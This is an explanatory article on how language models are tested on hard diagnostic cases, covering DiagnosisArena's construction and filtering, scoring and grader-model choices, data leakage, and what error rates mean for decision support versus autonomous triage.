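# Testing language models on hard diagnostic cases before clinical use: what the error rates mean for safety

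## How a diagnosis is made and how a model's diagnosis is scored

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing a very large amount of existing text. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Doctors and patients now ask them medical questions, and hospitals need to know how far to rely on the answers. Researchers try to measure this by giving models descriptions of patients whose final diagnosis is already known and calculating how often the model fails to name it. The meaning of this error rate depends on how doctors make a diagnosis and on which answers the test counts as correct.

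### The steps of a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, describes diagnosis as a cycle. A clinician gathers information by interviewing and examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting colleagues. After each round, the clinician interprets the findings and forms a working diagnosis, usually a ranked list of diseases that could explain them, called a differential diagnosis. The clinician shortens or reorders the list as new findings come in, until one disease explains them well enough to act on, though not necessarily with certainty. Treatment can begin before then, and the patient's response to it provides further evidence.

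In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman tells her family doctor that she has had a headache for three weeks and feels worn out. Many causes are possible, most of them harmless, with tension headache and a sinus infection among the most likely. The doctor asks about chewing, and she says her jaw aches halfway through a meal. The doctor asks about her eyes, and she remembers that the sight in her right eye went grey for a few minutes last week, which she had not thought worth mentioning. The artery at her right temple feels thick and tender, and blood tests show strong inflammation.

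Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden and permanent blindness, now moves to the top of the list. It is a must-not-miss diagnosis, one that causes death or serious harm if nobody recognises it in time. The doctor starts steroids the same afternoon and refers her for a biopsy of the artery. The biopsy later confirms the disease, and by then the headache has gone, which also fits the diagnosis.

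### What a written case leaves out

Most tests of diagnosis by language models are written-case tests, in which the model receives a complete written case and must name the disease. For this patient, the case would be one paragraph containing her age, the headache, the aching jaw, the greyed sight, the tender artery and the blood results. Other people have already asked the two questions that mattered, felt the artery, chosen the blood test, and left out her old knee operation and new reading glasses. The model only has to interpret the findings, and it does so once, so the score doesn't show whether it would have dropped a wrong first impression when the blood results came in.

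*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored models' questions and actions as well as their diagnoses. Clinicians wrote 333 simulated patients, and each model had to question the patient, order examinations and then record a diagnosis. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the right disease in 90.7% of cases, but it also asked every required question and completed every required action in only 29.4%. The second standard is harsh, since the median case lists four questions and five actions and a single omission fails it. Missed actions accounted for most of the drop. The model asked about 90% of the required questions but completed all the required actions in just 44% of cases. A right diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model would have examined the patient properly.

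### Rules for scoring an answer

Every test needs a reference diagnosis, the answer it treats as correct. This usually comes from the published case or the patient's record, and for the invented patient it is giant cell arteritis. Suppose a model reads her case and returns five diagnoses, the likeliest first:

1. Large-vessel vasculitis
2. Polymyalgia rheumatica
3. Giant cell arteritis
4. Trigeminal neuralgia
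5. Tension headache

Giant cell arteritis belongs to a family of diseases called large-vessel vasculitis. Polymyalgia rheumatica is a related illness that stiffens the shoulders and hips, and trigeminal neuralgia is nerve pain in the face.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first answer matches the reference diagnosis. Top-5 accuracy is the share in which any of its first five answers does. If the reference diagnosis is *r*th in the model's list, the case counts towards top-*k* accuracy when *r* ≤ *k*. Here *r* is 3, so the case counts towards top-5 accuracy but not top-1 accuracy.

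Test designers separately choose how close an answer must be to count as a match. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test built from published case reports, gave 2 points for an exact match, 1 for a broader category that includes the reference diagnosis and 0 for anything else. Only a 2 counted as correct. Several studies with physician graders use the Bond score instead, which runs from 0 to 5 and awards the full 5 when the correct diagnosis appears in the list. In other tests, the model picks from a set of options. The table applies these rules to the invented answer. The multiple-choice version offers giant cell arteritis, migraine, trigeminal neuralgia and shingles.

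| Rule | What counts as correct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1, exact match | The first diagnosis is the reference diagnosis | Wrong: it names only the family |
| Top-1, broader category allowed | The first diagnosis is the reference diagnosis or a category containing it | Right |
| Top-5, exact match | One of the five is the reference diagnosis | Right, at third place |
| Bond score | The list contains the correct diagnosis | 5 out of 5 |
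| Multiple choice | The chosen option is the reference diagnosis | Probably right: only one option is a vasculitis |

The strict rule seems pedantic here, because a doctor who read "large-vessel vasculitis" beside this patient's findings would probably start the same steroids on the same day. It seems more reasonable in a DiagnosisArena case where the reference diagnosis is Richter's transformation, the change of a slow leukaemia into an aggressive lymphoma, because a model that names only the lymphoma misses the leukaemia.

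Scoring a long list of answers has the opposite weakness, because it gives credit for educated guesses. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 no more than about the first 40 words of 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose case presentations typically run to more than 1,000 words. The correct diagnosis was among the model's first ten answers in 42% of cases, among its first three in 14%, and first in 12%. The model had so little information that much of the 42% must be guessing from age, sex and main complaint. A top-10 score on full cases includes some of the same guessing.

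Models score much higher when they are shown the answer options. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 exam questions, with the options shown and again with them hidden. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were hidden. Guessing explains only part of the difference, because a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The remaining 19 points probably come from eliminating implausible options and from recognising answers that the model could not have produced. Some of the fall may also be an artefact, since a question that asks for "the true statement" about a molar makes little sense without its options.

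*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using only cases where the task is to give a diagnosis. Across 1,035 cases and seven models, average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without them. This gap of 19.9 percentage points is smaller but still large.

Multiple choice is sometimes the harder format, however. *ClinEdge* (2026) compared the two formats on the same patients, images and clinical questions, and 16 of 42 pass-or-fail verdicts changed. Ten of those 16 were passes only in free response. A model's score depends a lot on who wrote the options and how. If the invented case had listed Takayasu arteritis, another large-vessel vasculitis, as an option, the model would have had to distinguish it from the correct diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) applied an automatic similarity measure to the multiple-choice version of DiagnosisArena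 and found that 26.4% of cases had a wrong option close enough to the right one to count as the same diagnosis. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the options for 18 of 70 cases did not include the reference diagnosis, so any choice counted as an error.

### Who decides that an answer matches

Free-text answers have to be graded on their meaning. "Temporal arteritis" is an older name for giant cell arteritis, but a program that only compares letters would mark it wrong. Physicians can judge such matches, but they are slow and expensive, and a large test produces thousands of answers. Researchers therefore often use a grader model, a second language model that compares each answer with the reference diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for this.

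The choice of grader can change a score by several points. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models and a group of physicians score the same answers to the *New England Journal* cases on the Bond scale. The physicians' mean was 88% of the maximum, while the models' means were 80%, 77% and 71%, so the models were too strict on this task. In *ROUNDS*, the grader model was too lenient. Fang and colleagues asked two resident physicians to review 70 graded diagnoses, and the physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the grader model had accepted. The sample is small, but if that rate held across the whole test, true accuracy without options would be well below the reported 57.0%.

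Physicians also disagree with each other when they score diagnoses. The two residents agreed with each other on 84.6% of items, while agreement between the residents and the grader model was 80.7%. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, agreement between physicians was 92% on the journal cases, where scores within one point of each other counted as agreeing, and 67% on a set of cases with a more detailed 19-point marking scheme. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. So a study can report high or low agreement for the same grader, depending on which experts it uses as the standard.

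Other evidence supports using models as graders. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of several models matched the main expert panel more closely than a second human panel did. Buckley and colleagues further trained a smaller model on at most a few dozen physician-scored cases, and on three of five tasks it then agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A well-checked grader model is probably good enough to rank models within one study, where the same grader applies the same rule to every answer. But a five-point gap between two studies with different graders may not reflect any difference between the models being tested.

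### Why researchers moved to hard cases

Early tests of medical language models took their questions from licensing examinations. The best known, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions about short patient stories, in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. GPT-4 answered 78.9% of them correctly without special prompting. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues reported in *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) that OpenAI's o1-preview, released that September, reached 96.0%. In early 2025, Zhu and colleagues wrote that leading models exceeded 90% on MedQA and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with medical sections.

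The models may have seen the questions before, since these sets are public. Nori and colleagues tested this by giving o1-preview the Japanese licensing examination of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended, and it scored 98.2%. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models to reconstruct a hidden question from its answer options, and the strongest models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on the questions a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Familiarity seems to help a little, though easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, and it does not explain most of the models' accuracy.

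A test cannot show which model is better if nearly all of them do well on it. In the September 2026 runs by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the four best models scored between 94.0% and 94.7% on MedQA, too close to separate statistically. A model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers scored 91.9%. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. Across four question sets, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and a newer model that checked the answer keys judged the keys for 65 of those questions to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

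Researchers turned to case reports from medical journals, which doctors tend to publish because the diagnosis was unusual or hard to reach. Models scored lower on these cases. OpenAI's o3 answered 93% of MedQA questions correctly, but only about half of those in DiagnosisArena, which is built from such reports.

Harder cases give scores room to rise again, but a harder test may still not resemble clinical work. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued that a medical test measures progress only if it captures the real task it is supposed to represent. Deborah Raji, a co-author, made a similar complaint in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, saying that current tests do not reflect the applications people have in mind.

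### What a score might inform

Those applications differ mainly in how much a clinician intervenes between the model and the patient. In decision support, a clinician sees the model's advice and makes the decision. In autonomous use, the model's output reaches the patient or determines the next step without a clinician's decision. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, treat these as parts of a spectrum and direct their safety objections at the autonomous end. The same error rate can have quite different safety implications at different points on that spectrum.

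A model that fails to rank the right disease first in one case out of ten might fail on the 74-year-old woman. If her doctor has asked it for a second opinion, the doctor has already felt the tender artery and can overrule a poor first answer. A list with giant cell arteritis in third place may even be useful as a reminder, so top-5 accuracy is a reasonable measure here. The doctor is a weaker safeguard if they tend to accept the model's advice when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

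A model that takes the history before a visit has a different job, which is to ask about her jaw and her sight and pass the answers on. A score on written cases hardly measures this, because those cases already include the answers. Whether this use counts as decision support depends on what the clinician does next. The clinician can catch an omission by repeating the important questions, but may never learn that her sight went grey if they rely on the model's summary.

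In triage without a clinician, the model's answer determines how soon somebody sees her, so the urgency it assigns matters more than the exact name of the disease. A strict top-1 test would count both "Large-vessel vasculitis, go to hospital today" and "Tension headache, book a routine appointment" as one error each. The first answer might save her sight. The second is undertriage, which means sending a patient to less urgent care than the condition needs, and no one is there to catch it. Sivanathan and colleagues make the same point about bleeding around the brain, another cause of headache, where missing the disease is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

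When a model advises patients directly, no clinician is involved at the start or the end of the process. The woman would describe her own symptoms, perhaps mentioning only the headache and the tiredness, and then decide for herself what to do with the reply. In one randomised study that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers supplied the full description, but in fewer than 34.5% when members of the public described the problem themselves.

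## DiagnosisArena: how the test was built and why scores on it are low

OpenAI's o3 failed about half the cases in DiagnosisArena. Much of that error rate comes from how the test's makers chose the cases and marked the answers. Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released the test in May 2025, and it appeared in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026.

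### From 4,175 case reports to 1,113 cases

Zhu and colleagues started with 4,175 case reports from ten medical journals. A published report usually includes the treatment and how the patient fared, and either can give the diagnosis away. For example, a patient who recovers on tuberculosis drugs probably had tuberculosis. The researchers therefore cut those sections. They then had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the rest into case information, physical examination, diagnostic tests and final diagnosis, with instructions to delete any phrase that named a suspected disease. Scans and microscope slides are included only as titles and descriptions, so the model being tested never has to read an image. The finished cases are on average about two and a half times as long as a MedQA question.

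The researchers then removed the easy cases. GPT-4o and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and the medical model Baichuan-M1, each attempted every case twice, and the researchers deleted any case that a model diagnosed correctly even once. Six models then judged whether each remaining case contained enough clues to lead a careful reader to the diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases that all six accepted. These two steps left 1,783 cases.

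In the last stage, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, diagnosed each case eight times. The researchers dropped a case if those attempts reached no consensus on a diagnosis related to the reference diagnosis. This check partly works against the earlier filter because it removes the cases R1 did worst on. Board-certified physicians then read the remaining cases and removed those with missing information or an ambiguous diagnosis.

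The final test has 1,113 cases in 28 specialties. Of these, 488 came from *JAMA*, 254 from *Cell*, 192 from *Annals of Internal Medicine* and 87 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### What the models scored

Each model had to rank the five diagnoses it considered most likely. GPT-4o graded the lists under the exact-match rule. The table shows some of the scores, along with the part each model played in building the test.

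| Model | Part in building the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | None reported | 51.12% |
| o3-mini | None reported | 45.82% |
| o1 | Judged whether the clues were sufficient | 31.09% |
| QwQ-32B | None reported | 25.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Judged the clues; ran the consensus check | 17.79% |
| Baichuan-M1 | Filtered out easy cases | Below 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Filtered out easy cases; judged the clues | About 4% |

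The figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the 13.66-point lead that Zhu and colleagues report for R1 over it.

The best reported score differs between versions of the paper. The May 2025 abstract reports 51.12% for o3 (569 of 1,113 cases), but the results section of the same version still names o3-mini as the best model. The o3 run was probably added late. The abstract Zhu and colleagues published in July 2026 reports o3-mini's 45.82% as the best score and does not mention o3.

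A larger uncertainty is whether the percentages measure top-1 or top-5 accuracy. The researchers calculated both, but they call these scores simply "accuracy". If 51.12% is top-5 accuracy, the right disease was missing from o3's list in almost half the cases, and the list would often not have helped a doctor who wanted a reminder of overlooked possibilities. If it is top-1 accuracy, the full list must have contained the right disease more often than that.

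### A loose strand in the heart

Zhu and colleagues examine one case in detail. A man in his mid-60s had had palpitations, breathlessness and dizziness for half a year, and a portable heart monitor recorded atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. An ultrasound scan showed a thin, highly mobile strand in the left ventricular outflow tract, the passage through which blood leaves the heart's main pumping chamber. A second ultrasound, taken from inside the gullet, measured the strand at about 25 mm and suggested that it was attached either to the base of the mitral valve or to the back wall of the passage. An MRI scan could not show the strand, but it incidentally showed a slight displacement of the ring that anchors the mitral valve.

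The reference diagnosis is accessory mitral valve tissue, which is extra valve tissue present from birth. Of the eight models whose answers the researchers print, only o3-mini got it right. Its first answer was "anomalous (accessory) mitral valve chordae", meaning extra cords like those that tether the valve. Cords are only one form the extra tissue can take, so even under the exact-match rule somebody had to judge the answer close enough. Six of the other seven models ranked papillary fibroelastoma, a small benign tumour, first or second. Blood clots, infection and other growths filled most of the remaining places.

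Zhu and colleagues conclude from R1's wrong answer that the model never considered accessory valve tissue, disregarded the evidence for it and fell back on common diseases. R1's written reasoning, which they reproduce in an appendix, only partly supports this. The model did consider a loose mitral leaflet or cord, but rejected it because the ultrasound taken from the gullet "didn't link it to the mitral valve". It also considered a congenital band, but rejected that because such bands seldom cause symptoms. And papillary fibroelastoma is uncommon, which doesn't fit the claim that the model fell back on common diseases.

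R1 made a more specific mistake. It failed to take into account that the gullet ultrasound had shown the base of the mitral valve as a possible point of attachment. The mistake is partly understandable, since the first scan found no definite connection to either valve and the case text calls the MRI finding incidental. But it is still a failure of reasoning, and it could matter in a clinic because R1's list would remind a cardiologist of tumours, clots and infection, but not that the patient might have been born with the strand.

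### How the construction lowers the scores

The early filtering had the largest reach. It removed 2,392 of the 4,175 cases, or 57%, before the physicians saw any. Some of those cases were easy, and others lacked sufficient clues. Zhu and colleagues do not say how many fell into each group, so nobody can recover what a model would have scored on the original pool. But simple arithmetic shows how much the answer could differ from the published score:

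score on the whole pool = (share removed × score on removed cases) + (share kept × score on kept cases)

Suppose all the removed cases were easy and o1 would have solved 90% of them, while its published score of 31% holds for the rest. Its score on the whole pool would then be 0.57 × 90% + 0.43 × 31%, or about 65%. The same model would have an error rate of about 35% instead of 69%.

The assumption that every removed case was easy is generous to o1. If only half of them were easy, and o1 solved 10% of the others because they lacked enough clues, the result would be about 42%. The published score is therefore a poor estimate of how o1 does on journal cases in general, let alone on ordinary patients, whose case mix would require a further adjustment.

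Filtering lowered scores most for the three models used to do it, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Baichuan-M1, because it removed every case that any of them solved in the first round. Their scores are above zero only because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that solves a case 30% of the time has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of missing it in two attempts, and may then solve it in the final test. DeepSeek-V3's 4% score is mostly a result of this procedure and gives almost no information about how well the model diagnoses.

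Related models' scores may have been lowered too. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so R1 probably shares some of V3's weaknesses. That might be why R1 scored eight points below QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model from another company.

Even without a filter, the pool would have contained many rare conditions, because journals favour them. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the DiagnosisArena cases. One patient had skin plaques caused by gadolinium, a metal in the dye used for MRI scans. Another had a skin infection with a yeast called *Trichosporon mycotoxinivorans*. A family doctor could go a whole career without seeing either, and a model that failed on both might still be very good at diagnosing common complaints such as headaches and coughs.

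Strict matching lowers the scores further, as in the Richter's transformation case, where a model that names only the lymphoma fails. Partly correct answers like this seem to have been common. When Zhu and colleagues made a multiple-choice version of the test, they took the wrong options mainly from partly correct answers by o1 and R1. They do not report what share of answers earned the single point for a broader category, so the size of the strict rule's effect on the scores is unknown.

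Bayeshi and colleagues, who work for the medical software company John Snow Labs, ran newer models on a 915-case version of the test. They used two grader models, both told to accept synonyms and to accept a longer answer if its main diagnosis was right. The graders agreed on 86–87% of verdicts, so for roughly one answer in seven the result depended on which grader marked it. Even under these rules, the best general-purpose models scored only about 51% on their first answer, which suggests that strict matching is far from the only reason scores are low. The two studies tested different models, though, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Bayeshi and colleagues also warn that a single reference answer can exclude alternatives that a clinician would find reasonable.

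GPT-4o both filtered the cases and graded the answers. As grader, it is given the reference diagnosis, so it does not have to solve the case, but it still has to judge whether two names refer to the same disease or whether one disease is a type of another. Because the filter kept only diseases that GPT-4o had failed to name, its grading may well be less reliable here than on familiar conditions. It could reject a valid synonym or accept a different disease with a similar name.

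Zhu and colleagues don't report comparing GPT-4o's grades with those of physicians. Newer graders might do better. In *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, Philipp (2026) compared nine grader models with ten practising physicians on a German test of 3,800 items, and found clinician-level agreement but a lack of clinical caution.

The multiple-choice version is not a cleaner measure. o1 doubled its score to 61.90% on it, while Baichuan-M1 rose from below 10% to 58.31%, so the gap between them shrank from more than 20 points to less than four. Part of the reason may be that o1 had produced the wrong options itself and so was more likely than Baichuan-M1 to find them plausible. The wording of the options can also help a model that is unsure. In the question on Richter's transformation, the correct option is by far the longest and contains the names of two of the others, so an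 experienced exam-taker could guess it without knowing the diagnosis.

### Whether the low scores show a gap in reasoning

Zhu and colleagues conclude that current models still rely on reproducing knowledge and have not learned to reason through the details of a difficult case. They present this as a warning to anyone who wants to deploy such models safely. Their main evidence is that models trained to reason step by step did better. QwQ-32B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max, both of which scored below 20%, and R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

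These comparisons are weaker than they look. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both answer without extended reasoning, so when the researchers deleted every case these models could solve, they removed many of the cases on which that style of answering works. This was bound to make reasoning models look better by comparison, and almost any competent model would have beaten DeepSeek-V3 on cases chosen partly because DeepSeek-V3 had failed them. Reasoning probably does help with hard diagnoses, but the 13.66-point lead doesn't show how much.

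Later work better supports the claim that knowledge alone is not enough. Bayeshi and colleagues tested their company's small medical model, which answers 89.4% of MedQA questions correctly, and it scored 23.99% on DiagnosisArena. They then had the same model list the facts of the case, search the medical literature, propose a few candidate diagnoses, and compare each with quoted findings before choosing one. Accuracy rose by 36 percentage points.

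The developers attribute the gain to the disciplined procedure, which may explain part of it. Some of the gain might also come from looking up the answer, or something close to it. The literature search covers more than 200 million scholarly records, which could include the case reports Zhu and colleagues used to build the test.

In *Graph of States*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how models reason through problems that start from incomplete evidence, such as medical diagnosis and faults in large computer systems. The models sometimes invented evidence that suited a favoured hypothesis, held on to explanations that the evidence had ruled out, or stopped at a surface symptom without finding its cause. Luo and colleagues were promoting their own remedy for these faults, so they had a reason to look for them. Still, R1's handling of the gullet ultrasound fits the pattern, since it rejected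 the correct part of the heart because of a finding that the case did not contain.

So the models do have a real weakness in reasoning, though the scores make it look larger than it is. Drawing conclusions about safe deployment from that weakness is harder to defend. Zhu and colleagues describe a substantial gap between the models' performance and what professional diagnosis requires, but they measured only the models. Physicians checked the cases for gaps and ambiguities, but the paper reports no physician's score on them. A specialist might have got 80% of these cases right, or 30%. At least one similar test did include human experts. *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals* (2026) reports that the experts kept an advantage within their own fields, while models did better across a broader range of specialties.

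The published DiagnosisArena results also do not show how many of a model's errors involved a must-not-miss diagnosis, so a hospital cannot use them to work out how many of its own patients would be harmed. It can reasonably conclude that a model's answer to a puzzling case needs checking, even when the record contains all the clues needed.

### Whether the models had seen the cases before

The scores could also be too high if models remembered some of the published case reports from their training data. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy across publication years. If memory raised the scores much, accuracy should be lower on reports published after a model's training data ended.

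Zhu and colleagues first tried the method on 690 reports from 2022 to 2024. Accuracy stayed roughly level across those years for GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both DeepSeek models. Baichuan-M1 did slightly worse on the 2024 reports, which the researchers took as a sign that it might have seen some of the older ones. On DiagnosisArena itself, scores varied more from year to year but showed no clear trend over a decade. The researchers concluded that leakage had not distorted the results.

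The check could have missed a moderate effect. If the 1,113 cases were spread evenly over ten years, each year would have about 110, and chance could move the yearly score of a model with 30% accuracy by eight or nine points in either direction. The researchers also left out 2025 because too few reports had appeared. Those cases would have been the most useful, since the newer models' training data may well extend into 2024, and few of the remaining reports would be too recent to appear in it.

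The filter also complicates the second comparison. The researchers had already deleted the cases that GPT-4o solved, including any it had memorised. The filtering models would therefore be expected to show a level trend on the remaining cases whether or not they had memorised part of the original pool.

Leakage does not help explain the low scores, because it would have raised them. It matters more for later models. The test and its answers have been public since May 2025, so any model trained after that may have seen them. Comparing scores by the cases' publication year would not reveal this, because the release exposed cases from every year at once.

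## Other tests on written cases, and how scores have moved since 2025

DiagnosisArena scores only the final diagnosis, so a model that names the right disease for a bad reason gets full credit. Two other tests from 2025 also use published cases, but they record more of how a model reaches its answer.

### Two tests that look beyond the final answer

In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with 98,994 freely available case reports. They kept those containing the word "differential", because such reports usually explain why the doctors rejected other diseases. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn each report into a case, a diagnosis and a list of the doctors' reasons. After quality checks with o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14,489 cases remained. The researchers set aside 897 with especially clear reasoning as the test and released most of the others for training.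 Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they did not remove cases that models could already solve.

Four physicians reviewed 100 of the cases and judged that in 92% the diagnosis was faithful to the report and followed reasonably from the case text. Even a perfect diagnostician might therefore fail on some of the others.

Wu and colleagues measured reasoning by what they call recall:

recall = the average, over all cases, of (doctors' reasons that the model also mentions ÷ all the doctors' reasons)

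One patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The doctors ruled out a return of the disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug, and other illnesses or drug use, and diagnosed schizophrenia. A small Llama model answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis". Its reasoning included only one of the three alternatives the doctors ruled out, a return of Wilson disease, so its recall for the case was one in three.

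DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64%. That figure is probably generous, because the measure has no penalty for bad reasons and models that wrote more tended to score higher. For each case, the researchers also scored the reasoning from a correct attempt if the model had made one. They could not score o3 because OpenAI does not release its full reasoning.

Wu and colleagues report accuracy of 48% for R1 and 64.5% for o3, but they count a case as solved if any of ten separate attempts was right. On a single attempt, R1 scored 32.0% and o3 scored 47.0%. A doctor who ran a model ten times might get several different diagnoses, with nothing to show which one was correct.

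*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces CPC-Bench, a test built from the clinicopathologic conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences, accounts of which the journal has published since 1923, an expert physician works through a difficult case in front of colleagues. CPC-Bench draws on 7,102 conferences and has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. Besides naming the disease, models must propose the next test, find the paper that supports a medical claim, and interpret images.

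One task tests diagnosis as a case unfolds. The researchers divided 377 recent cases into events, such as the three months a patient spent at home before admission, and revealed up to five of them one at a time. After the first event, o3 listed the correct disease among its possible diagnoses in 27% of cases and GPT-4o did in 24%. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o. The two models started almost level, so most of o3's advantage came from making better use of later findings. The findings arrived in the order of the published case, so neither model had to decide what to ask.

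Across all the text tasks, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both averaged 76%. CaBot, a system by the same researchers that lets o3 search 1.6 million abstracts and read two similar past cases, averaged 81%. These averages include tasks such as finding citations, so they can't be used to work out error rates for diagnosis. On finding citations, o3 scored 27% and CaBot scored 54%.

### Scores in 2026

Scores since 2025 have risen most clearly on the multiple-choice version of DiagnosisArena. In May 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that o1 chose the right diagnosis in 61.90% of cases on the full set. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on the 915 publicly available cases for *Jev in Medicine* (2026), and the model was right in 82.4%. The error rate fell by more than half in sixteen months, although o1 may have been at a disadvantage because some of the wrong options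 came from its own mistakes.

| Test | 2025 score | Newest score for a later model |
|---|---|---|
| DiagnosisArena, multiple choice | 61.9% (o1) | 82.4% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| DiagnosisArena, free answer | 51.1% (o3) | About 51% (best general-purpose models) |
| MedCaseReasoning, one attempt | 47.0% (o3) | None found |
| CPC-Bench, text tasks | 76% (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | None found |

GPT-6 Sol's 82.4% should not be compared with o3's 51.12%, because o3 had to write its own diagnoses. There is less sign of progress on tests that require this. The best general-purpose models that Bayeshi and colleagues tested in 2026 also scored about 51%, counting first answers only. That is an improvement if o3's score counted all five answers, but almost no change if it counted only the first. *EviDx* (2026) describes another test of written diagnoses, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on only 100 of the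 cases. In a sample of that size, chance can move a score near 50% by ten points in either direction.

Nobody seems to have published a MedCaseReasoning score for a leading 2026 model. *MultiDx* (2026) used 300 MedCaseReasoning test cases, but its underlying model was the older DeepSeek-R1. Buckley and colleagues revised their paper in 2026 and used GPT-5.4 in a separate study of rare diseases, but their benchmark scores are for models from 2025. They also run a public leaderboard that accepts new models.

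Newer models would probably do better on both tests. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol 34 recent cases from the same hospital conferences, each with six possible diagnoses, and it chose the right one in 28.

Researchers can still write tests on which current models do badly. In October 2026, *ClinEdge* reported that none of seven systems passed more than 8 of 32 unusual real cases, which it described as within the reach of a surgical trainee. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 21% in kidney medicine to 48% in neurology. As with DiagnosisArena, such low scores may be due more to the choice of cases than to a halt in progress.

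Scores also vary between studies that use the same kind of case. Wu and colleagues ran o3 on 302 of the journal's conferences, and it named the right disease on a single attempt in 43.0% of them. The older o1 ranked the right disease first in 52% of 143 such conferences, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service that summarised the study. o1 is unlikely to be better at diagnosis than o3. The studies used different cases, and probably different instructions and graders.

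### General models and products built for doctors

Many doctors use products made for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of these products with general models by Krithik Viswanath and colleagues. The general models did better on all three sets of questions. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives some of the scores:

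| Questions | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing examination | 97.4% (Gemini, the highest) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Health conversations | 77.0% to 88.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The third set consisted of real questions from physicians. On these, the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search, according to the part of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

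*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the heated debate that followed. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and could not be reproduced, and that the study had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The reproducibility complaint has some merit because, as Spichak notes, the researchers released their marking scheme and sample questions from the third set, but not the whole set. The conversations came from HealthBench, a test made by OpenAI, which may have helped GPT. But Gemini and Claude also beat the specialised tools on it, by at least 14 points.

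*Sage-Med* (2026), a larger study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had a similar result. It compared models on 45 public medical benchmarks, many of them with images. The best existing medical model averaged 59.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 71.5%. A product's medical branding is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. But Viswanath and colleagues did not test difficult diagnoses, so their results do not show which tool a doctor should consult about a puzzling case.

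### Why a written-case score can be too high

GPT-6 Sol's training data may have included DiagnosisArena's answers, since the model's knowledge cut-off, in April 2026, came almost a year after the test's release. Its score fell by only 3.2 points, to 79.2%, when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho turned its reasoning off. Memorization of some answers could explain the small drop, but so could broader medical knowledge than earlier models had.

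Buckley and colleagues checked whether the cases had leaked into training data by comparing scores on older and newer cases, and found them similar. But o3's training data ends in May 2024 and their cases end in February 2025. If the 377 cases were spread evenly over the decade, only about 28 would be new to o3, too few to rule out a ten-point advantage on the older cases. None of the cases would be new to models trained in 2026.

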